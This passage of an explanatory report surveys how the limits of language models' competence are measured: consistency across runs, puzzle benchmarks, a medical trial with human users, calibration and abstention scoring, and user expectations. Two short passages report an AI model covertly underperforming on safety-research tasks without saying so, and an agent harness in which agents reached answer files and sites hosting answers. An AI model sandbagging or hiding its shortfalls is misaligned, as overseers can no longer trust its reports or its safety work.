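High consistency doesn't always mean success, because an agent that fails a task all five times also scores 1. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded 16.7% of the time, but its consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of all but four others. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Consistent failure is probably part of the explanation too.

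Someone who needs every run to succeed can measure that directly. If a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time and the runs are independent, it succeeds four times in a row only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). arachnemag reports that on a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of tasks on a single attempt and 21% on all four attempts. If every task had the same 37% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%, so the model must handle some tasks much more dependably than others. Repeated runs of METR's tasks also suggested this.

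This problem would disappear if models improved until they were always right, because they would then always be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that agents are still far from perfect on realistic work. They also grant that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless.

### What tools can hide

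Before publishing their final results, the Princeton researchers audited the harness they had used for GAIA. A missing software component had made the agent fail every task involving an Excel file. The agent could also reach a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases it had gone straight to a website hosting a copy. The researchers fixed the Excel problem, removed the answers from the file and blocked the common sites.

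Before these repairs, a broken tool caused the model's failures on spreadsheets, and a tool that gave too much help may have caused some of its successes on hard research questions. A reader of the results could reasonably have concluded that spreadsheets lay outside the model's boundary and that some of those research questions lay inside it. The model's average score would not have revealed either error.

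### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started the best-known argument over whether a test had found a limit of competence or a limit of the test. The researchers gave models four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually larger. They compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without step-by-step reasoning, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and analysed 25 answers for each size of puzzle.

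Models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Accuracy fell to zero for both on large puzzles. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise, and that their reasoning had a fundamental limit.

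One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to write out. The last column below adds an imaginary model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

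| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a flawless list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

No model could write out a solution for 13 disks within the 64,000-token limit, but the limit doesn't explain the collapse because, as Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed before reaching nine disks. Lawsen argues instead that the models stopped early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it was cutting the list short to avoid excessive length.

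The imaginary model in the last column is equally good at every move, but its success rate falls from 88% to 2% as the puzzle grows from seven disks to twelve, because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake. On a graph with disks along the bottom, this would look like a collapse. A real model's apparent collapse could also have this cause. Lawsen makes a similar calculation but doubts that it describes real models, since they can adapt the form of their answers.

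Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is limited evidence of competence, because the program is a textbook exercise that the models could have reproduced from memory, and someone who can write it might still make mistakes when moving the disks by hand.

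Both results can therefore be right about different boundaries. A 15-disk puzzle is within the model's boundary when a computer can run the program, but a model that has to carry out a long procedure step by step may fail at eight or nine disks. That limit matters for any work where the steps can't be handed to a program.

The other disputed puzzle was River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The Apple researchers used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so every model scored zero on those versions, and a more capable model would have too.

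Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) then repeated the tests using only solvable crossings. Models solved some with more than 100 pairs, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, because once the boat holds four, any number of pairs can cross by repeating a routine. The apparent boundary for large crossings therefore came from the test, though the one for the Tower of Hanoi seems to have been at least partly real.

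### Getting a model to show what it can do

Asking for a program instead of a list is an example of elicitation, which means trying to bring out what a model can do. Testers can also try other prompts, add tools or train the model further. If one of these works, the earlier failure was at least partly due to the test conditions. If none works, a better attempt might still succeed, so testers can more easily show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one.

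How hard an evaluator should try to get the best performance from a model depends on the purpose of the test. Someone checking whether a model could help an attacker should try very hard, since attackers will. Someone predicting how well it will serve ordinary customers should use the prompts that customers write, because an expert's prompts would make the boundary look wider than it is for those customers.

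A low score can also reflect unwillingness rather than inability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

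### The Oxford trial

The largest gap in this section appeared when researchers added human users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might be relevant.

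The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

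The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. This table shows how the models did alone, and how often they mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant:

| Model | Alone: right course of action | Alone: relevant condition | In conversation: relevant condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

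Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the boundary is set at 90% success, naming a relevant condition was inside it for all three models working alone but far outside it for any of them working with a user.

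The share of cases in which a relevant condition came up fell from about 95% for the models alone to about 69% in conversations with participants, then roughly halved between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

The first loss arose partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the cause could be stress. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

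The second loss came from choosing among the models' suggestions. An average conversation contained 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, and 39% of those were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask. A doctor who knew every disease but only answered the questions put to them would lack part of a doctor's competence. If we count that kind of questioning as part of the skill, some of the first loss is due to the model's own limits rather than to its users or situation.

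The usual tests without human users did not predict these results. The models did well on 236 related questions from medical licensing exams, with some scores above 80% on topics where their users scored below 20%. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and it did well on different scenarios. This is a reason for caution about Laban and Hayashi's results too. Laban and Hayashi offer their simulation as a way to study models, not users, and it probably can't show how often real conversations go wrong.

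The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its three models are now well out of date. The participants were also imagining an illness, usually a common one, rather than having one. Newer models would probably do better on their own. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether users would also do better or whether the gap between the models' performance alone and their users' performance would grow. Finding out would take another trial with people.

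### Which conditions to name

A claim about a competence boundary should therefore name the model version and settings, the harness and tools, the form in which requests arrive, the number of attempts, and who uses the answer and how. For example, a law firm might write that when a paralegal pastes a whole contract into its contract tool, with standard settings and no web access, the first translation has no serious errors in 95% of cases, and that a lawyer then checks the result. The lawyer's check matters because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

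So many conditions create a practical problem. Six conditions with three options each give 729 combinations, and it takes about 300 successes in a row to establish a rate of 99% for just one of them. Testers will have to group the combinations and say how. One strict way is to require success across a whole set 𝒞 of conditions:

B(M, 𝒞, t) = { x : P(M succeeds on x under C) ≥ t for every C in 𝒞 }

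The alternative is to average the success rates across the set of wordings. Suppose a model handles four wordings of a request 98% of the time and a fifth 58% of the time. The average is 90%, so with a 90% threshold the request is inside the boundary by the average but outside it by the strict rule. The average suits a company that receives all five wordings equally often, but a customer who always uses the fifth will see the model succeed only 58% of the time.

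A boundary with this many qualifications can still be tested if someone can check the conditions before seeing the result. Anyone can tell whether the paralegal pasted in the whole contract. If the paralegal did, and the translations still fail more than 5% of the time, the law firm's claim is false. The boundary would be meaningless if the conditions amounted to "whenever the model is used properly" and every failure counted as improper use.

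When we say that someone can drive, we usually leave out conditions such as being awake and not being on sheet ice, because listeners assume them. Language models are too new, and people use them in too many ways, for listeners to do the same, so a statement of what a model can do needs to include its conditions. Some conditions will turn out not to matter much, as random tool failures hardly mattered to most of the Princeton agents, and testers can then drop them from the statement. The Oxford trial suggests that the user will be one of the last conditions they can drop.

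## Whether a model can tell where its competence ends

Users could manage without knowing where a model's competence ends if the model answered only the requests it was likely to get right and declined the rest. The parent with the medicine label would no longer have to choose between success rates for Portuguese, photographs and children's doses. This requires a signal that separates the model's successes from its failures before anyone checks the answers. The signal might be the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigns to its own words, or a pattern in its internal activity.

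### Answering above a cut-off

In selective prediction, a model assigns each request a confidence score and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. The method trades coverage, the share of requests the model answers, against the error rate among those answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the underlying rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work, in which a system answers only when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by how serious an error would be.

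Suppose a model answers ten requests, stating confidences of 99, 97, 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45 and 30%. Its answers at 85, 60, 45 and 30% are wrong and the other six are right.

| Cut-off | Requests answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 80% | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 0% |

A stricter cut-off usually lowers the error rate, but not always. Raising it from 70% to 80% increases the error rate because it discards a right answer and keeps the wrong one. The last row has no errors, but it contains only four answers, too few to rule out a true success rate of 50%.

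This model is overconfident, since its average confidence is 75% but only 60% of its answers are right. Its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones well. When each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 22 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.92. Calibration and discrimination are therefore separate. A user can correct for poor calibration by grading some past answers and moving the cut-off, but poor discrimination is harder to fix. A model that gave 60% confidence for all ten requests would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

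### A price for wrong answers

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help, so developers who train and select models for high scores end up favouring models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a threshold t in the question and scoring answers as follows:

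- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points

If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p > t, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for t = 0.75.) This rule is equivalent to the break-even threshold L/(G + L), with a gain G = 1 and a loss L = t/(1 − t).

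With t = 0.75, the model in the example would score 6 − 4 × 3 = −6 if it answered all ten requests. If it answered only when its stated confidence exceeded 75%, it would score 5 − 3 = 2, and with a cut-off of 90% it would score 4. The stricter cut-off does better because the model's stated confidence of 75% is too high. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it correctly chooses when to answer at every threshold, whether or not it states its confidence as a number.

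The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the scoring matters. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column gives each model's score per 100 questions under the rule with t = 0.5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
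| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess every time, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the table came from declining to answer rather than from less knowledge.

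They also gave the rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A score below zero at t = 0.75 means that a model was right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it answered.

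Scores improved when each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's score at t = 0.5, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30 per question. This check misses any error that the model makes the same way both times, like the errors one of the imaginary translators always made in contracts.

More abstention doesn't show that a model is following the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the increase came almost entirely from the option to abstain rather than from the threshold. The models also abstained on many questions they could have answered correctly, since they were right on 35% to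 61% of the questions when they had to answer.

Without the extra line, some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if their estimate of being right stays the same. Moon then gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. Even then, their decisions barely changed with the threshold. Small models may just be bad at this, but the result shows that having an estimate of success and acting on it are different skills.

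### Whether the model has the fact

Some gaps in a model's knowledge follow from the way developers train it. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict the next word will invent facts at a rate of at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline to answer such questions. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, therefore says hallucinations are not inevitable.

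To decline the right questions, a model needs a usable estimate of whether it knows the answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability p that each answer was right. One question asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The study scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between p and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

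Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, did worst at 0.367.

The Brier score mixes accuracy with self-knowledge, but we can partly separate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was clearly better, so its confidence carried information about which answers were right. Some of that information may only separate one type of question from another, because the test mixed arithmetic, which was easy for most models, with questions that nobody could answer without having been there.

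Strong results on this test don't carry over to every setting. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit, tested models that answer questions as agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often than that. The share of confident errors depended on the scoring method, but a substantial number remained under every method the auditors tried. No model declined to answer, though the audit gave no credit for declining.

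A model's stated confidence may also leave out information that its word probabilities contain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) read GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers and corrected them with a single adjustment. The corrected confidence closely tracked the error rate and was the best predictor of when GPT-4o would abstain. GPT-4o's cut-off for abstaining was still poor. Moon cites a finding that it abstained on 47% of questions when the instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

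### Whether the question has an answer

Some questions cannot be answered as asked, even by a model that knows a great deal about the subject. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A good reply would be to ask for the weight.

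AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion, or leave out part of the context or the user's intention. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the replies, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

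The 20 models date from the time of GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their scores are out of date. Two of the comparisons may be less outdated. Larger versions of Llama abstained hardly any better than smaller ones, although they answer more questions correctly. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

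A likely reason is that this kind of training rewards correct final answers to problems that have one. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded checkable answers made abstention worse. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, made abstention better. So the failure was partly due to the model's policy on when to answer, which a developer can change without giving the model new knowledge.

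Newer models recognise their limits better when the format makes it easy to express doubt. On the unanswerable questions in ConfidenceBench, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, they usually lowered their confidence to 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They do much worse when they have to notice partway through a task that information is missing, as in Human-in-Loop-Bench, which withholds it from agents.

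### Whether the model will finish the job

Forecasting success on a long task is harder because success depends on many steps that the model hasn't yet taken. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. One copy of a model did the task, then another copy inspected the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. In separate tests, a copy made its estimate before the work began, from the task description and the existing code.

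| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

These AUROCs are not far above 0.5, the score for random guessing. All three models did slightly worse after seeing the finished work, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the forecast chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the solution failed.

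Watching the work in progress didn't help much either. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell for successes and failures alike.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its forecasts by almost the same amount whether the solution worked or not, so it got no better at telling good solutions from bad ones. A simple statistical correction made its original forecasts almost perfectly calibrated, but they still didn't separate good solutions from bad ones. A user who required a 90% chance of success would therefore have had to reject nearly all the work.

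In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied how such forecasts affect decisions. They offered models a series of nine small programming contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, and chose them so that a model could complete half. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

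The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failing, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more. Most of the gain came from greater caution, and they became only slightly better at predicting which contracts they could complete.

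Overconfidence also grows when the work gets harder. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to forecast their success at command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, by 38. On a harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' forecasts fell less than their success rates did. None of these three experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may forecast better.

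An outside predictor can do better than these self-forecasts. The demand-level assessors reached an average AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks. The comparison is loose because those benchmarks had short questions instead of long programming tasks, but it shows that a forecast for each request needn't come from the model itself.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for self-knowledge in a model's internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that declining to answer was a kind of default in the Claude model they studied. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress this default, allowing the model to answer. This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a person's name but doesn't know the fact requested, such as their date of birth.

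*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tests whether such a signal affects what a model writes. A person who isn't sure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can retreat to a safer claim, such as "in Australia". The researchers gave unfinished sentences of this kind to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Because Pythia's training data are public, they could check that names from Wikipedia were usually in the data and that their invented names were mostly absent.

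A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could distinguish real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. Another classifier could predict whether the next words would be specific or general. Yet the models strongly preferred specific completions whether the person was real or invented. Larger models preferred even a wrong specific answer to a correct general one.

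Pythia models were trained only to predict the next word, and the web text they learned from has few examples of falling back on a vaguer claim, so the experiment doesn't show that a modern assistant would behave the same way. It does show that a model can contain information about the boundary without that information affecting its answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning models, whose internal states indicate that a problem has no solution but whose answers often omit this.

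A model's internal activity can also reveal errors that its output probabilities don't. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared classifiers that read internal activity with measures based on the probabilities of the output words. The output-based measures detected errors at close to chance, and none of those the paper lists had an AUROC above 0.70. When the researchers switched on step-by-step reasoning, the model's accuracy on unaltered problems fell from 29.1% to 12.8%, but the internal classifier detected errors almost as well as before.

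A developer could use such a classifier to trigger a warning. But someone has to train it on examples with known outcomes and check that it still works on new kinds of requests. Most users of commercial models can't see the internal activity.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence scores, even badly calibrated ones, to produce a set of answers with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. For example, a clinic might have a model that scores 50 possible skin conditions for each photograph, and want a shortlist that includes the correct condition 90% of the time.

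1. The clinic collects 99 past cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model. This is the calibration set.
2. For each case, it records how badly the model scored the true condition, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
3. It sorts these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, q.
4. For a new patient, it lists every condition whose number is at most q.

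The guarantee follows from counting. The new patient's true condition also has a number, making 100 in all. If the new case is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the true condition on the list. In general, for n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the clinic takes the number with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

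The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a less accurate model produces longer lists. A list with one condition suggests that the case lies within the model's competence, while a list of twelve is a reason for the clinic to call a dermatologist.

However, the guarantee covers the average over all patients, not each kind of list. Suppose half the lists contain a single condition and 84% of those are right, while 96% of the longer lists include the true condition. The average is the guaranteed 90%, but a doctor who acts only on the single-condition lists will be wrong 16% of the time.

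The average can also hide worse results for one group of patients. If a tenth of the photographs show dark skin, the list could include the true condition for only 72% of those patients and 92% of the others, and the average would still be 90%. The clinic could calibrate separately for narrower reference classes, such as patients with dark skin or children with dark skin, but each would need its own calibration cases. For a 99% guarantee, a group with fewer than 99 cases would get a list of all 50 conditions every time.

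Free text adds a difficulty because it has no fixed list of 50 answers. A program first has to draw several candidate answers from the model, and if they are all wrong, no cut-off can put the right one on the list.

The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases come from a different source. Moon's experiment shows the danger, though it didn't use conformal prediction. It used marked answers to correct the models' confidence, then applied the threshold t outside the model. At t = 0.5, this clearly beat letting the models decide whether to answer, when the marked answers came from the same questions as the test. But a correction made on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, did worse at t = 0.75 than offering the models the option "I abstain".

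### Self-report and outside checks

When a model says "I am 90% sure", the statement is accurate if about nine in ten of the answers that come with it are right. Somebody has to check answers to find that out, and the result holds for the kind of requests they checked. Self-report also depends on how people ask for it, as the bug-hunting reviewers showed. It can mislead by omission as well as by poor calibration. GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks framed as safety research without saying so, and a user who relied on its own account of the work could have missed the shortfall.

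External tests alone give one success rate for a whole group of requests, but a model's confidence can sort the requests within that group by how likely the model is to succeed. This is useful even if the confidence numbers are too high, provided that the order is roughly right. The best models' confidence seems good enough for this on short factual questions. On long programming tasks, however, the models' forecasts tested so far barely separate successes from failures, and running the code's tests is a much safer way to decide what to accept.

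A housing association that uses a model to draft replies to complaints could combine the two. It would ask the model for a confidence score with each draft, have caseworkers mark a first batch as acceptable or not, and choose a cut-off score from the results. It would then need to test the cut-off on a fresh batch, because a cut-off tends to perform better on the batch used to choose it than on new drafts. If the model's confidence clears the cut-off on 60% of complaints, a fresh batch of 500 would contain about 300 such drafts. If caseworkers found all 300 acceptable, the association could be 95% confident that at least 99% of such drafts were acceptable, as long as the complaints and the model stayed the same. Caseworkers would write the other 40% of replies themselves.

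## What users infer about the boundary and what they can be told

Few users can mark 300 test cases the way the housing association could. Most people try a model on a few requests and decide from the answers what else to give it. Their view of where its competence ends depends on how they generalise from those results and on what the provider has told them.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this process into a formal framework. A person sees how a model f answered one question, x′, and forms a belief b(x | x′, f), between 0 and 1, that it would answer another question, x, correctly. The researchers call this rule the human generalisation function. The person then gives the model the questions it seems likely to get right. If h(x | f) is the share of those questions that take the form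 x, the model's performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) · s(x)

where s(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. Here the mix depends on the model, because people give more kinds of work to a model that has impressed them.

In their example, two models can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic. Having seen the second handle harder mathematics, the user assumes that it can do all mathematics. Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind:

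| Questions | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | Not asked | 100 wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Not asked | 100 right |
| Success rate in use | 100% | 67% |

The second model can answer everything the first can and more, yet it has a lower success rate in use. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model can answer every question another can, and neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions gives the weaker model the higher success rate.

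But a lower success rate doesn't necessarily leave the user worse off. If a right answer gains the user G and a wrong one loses them L, the first model gives the user 100G and the second gives 200G − 100L. The second is worse only if L is greater than G, meaning the break-even threshold for relying on an answer is above 50%. Even then, someone who can easily spot and discard wrong answers should prefer the second model.

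To find out how people generalise from one answer to another, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. BERT could predict whether people would revise their estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, so people's generalisations follow regular patterns. It also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

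The researchers then compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the real answers of eight models, all now long out of date. The score rewards confidence in questions the model gets right and doubt about those it gets wrong. As the user's success threshold rises, doubt about wrong answers counts for more. These are three of the eight:

| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
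| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at a threshold of 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it.

The figures support only the narrower conclusion that people were about as bad at anticipating the failures of the best model, GPT-4, as those of a weak one, Alpaca. They don't show that people would have had more failures by using GPT-4. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions that a model gets wrong. It implies that, on average, people gave those questions a little over a 60% chance of being answered correctly, and that the figure was only one or two points higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. The scoring also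 adjusts for how often each model is wrong, which removes GPT-4's main advantage.

### Expecting skills to go together

The calculus example depends on the user assuming that skill at harder mathematics implies skill at easier mathematics. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. People also seem to use themselves as a guide to what a model will prefer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf, and their predictions were closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's.

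If people expect AI to have human-like skills, its failure on an easy task should put them off more than its failure on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with forks. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

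Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and participants bought the chance at that price if their bid was at least as high. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth to you. The last column shows what a risk-neutral person would bid if they expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration.

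| Errors seen | Average bid | Bid that matches the demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People were less willing to use the tool after seeing more errors, but a fivefold difference in the error rate lowered their bids by only 6 cents, where the demonstrations would have justified 20. The gap may be partly due to caution, and partly to participants having to write their own prompts.

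The average bid fell to 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and to 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, they also lowered the bids of participants who had seen five errors and who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raux and Dreyfuss in which people rated an AI as less accurate after an error on an easy task, so the question isn't settled.

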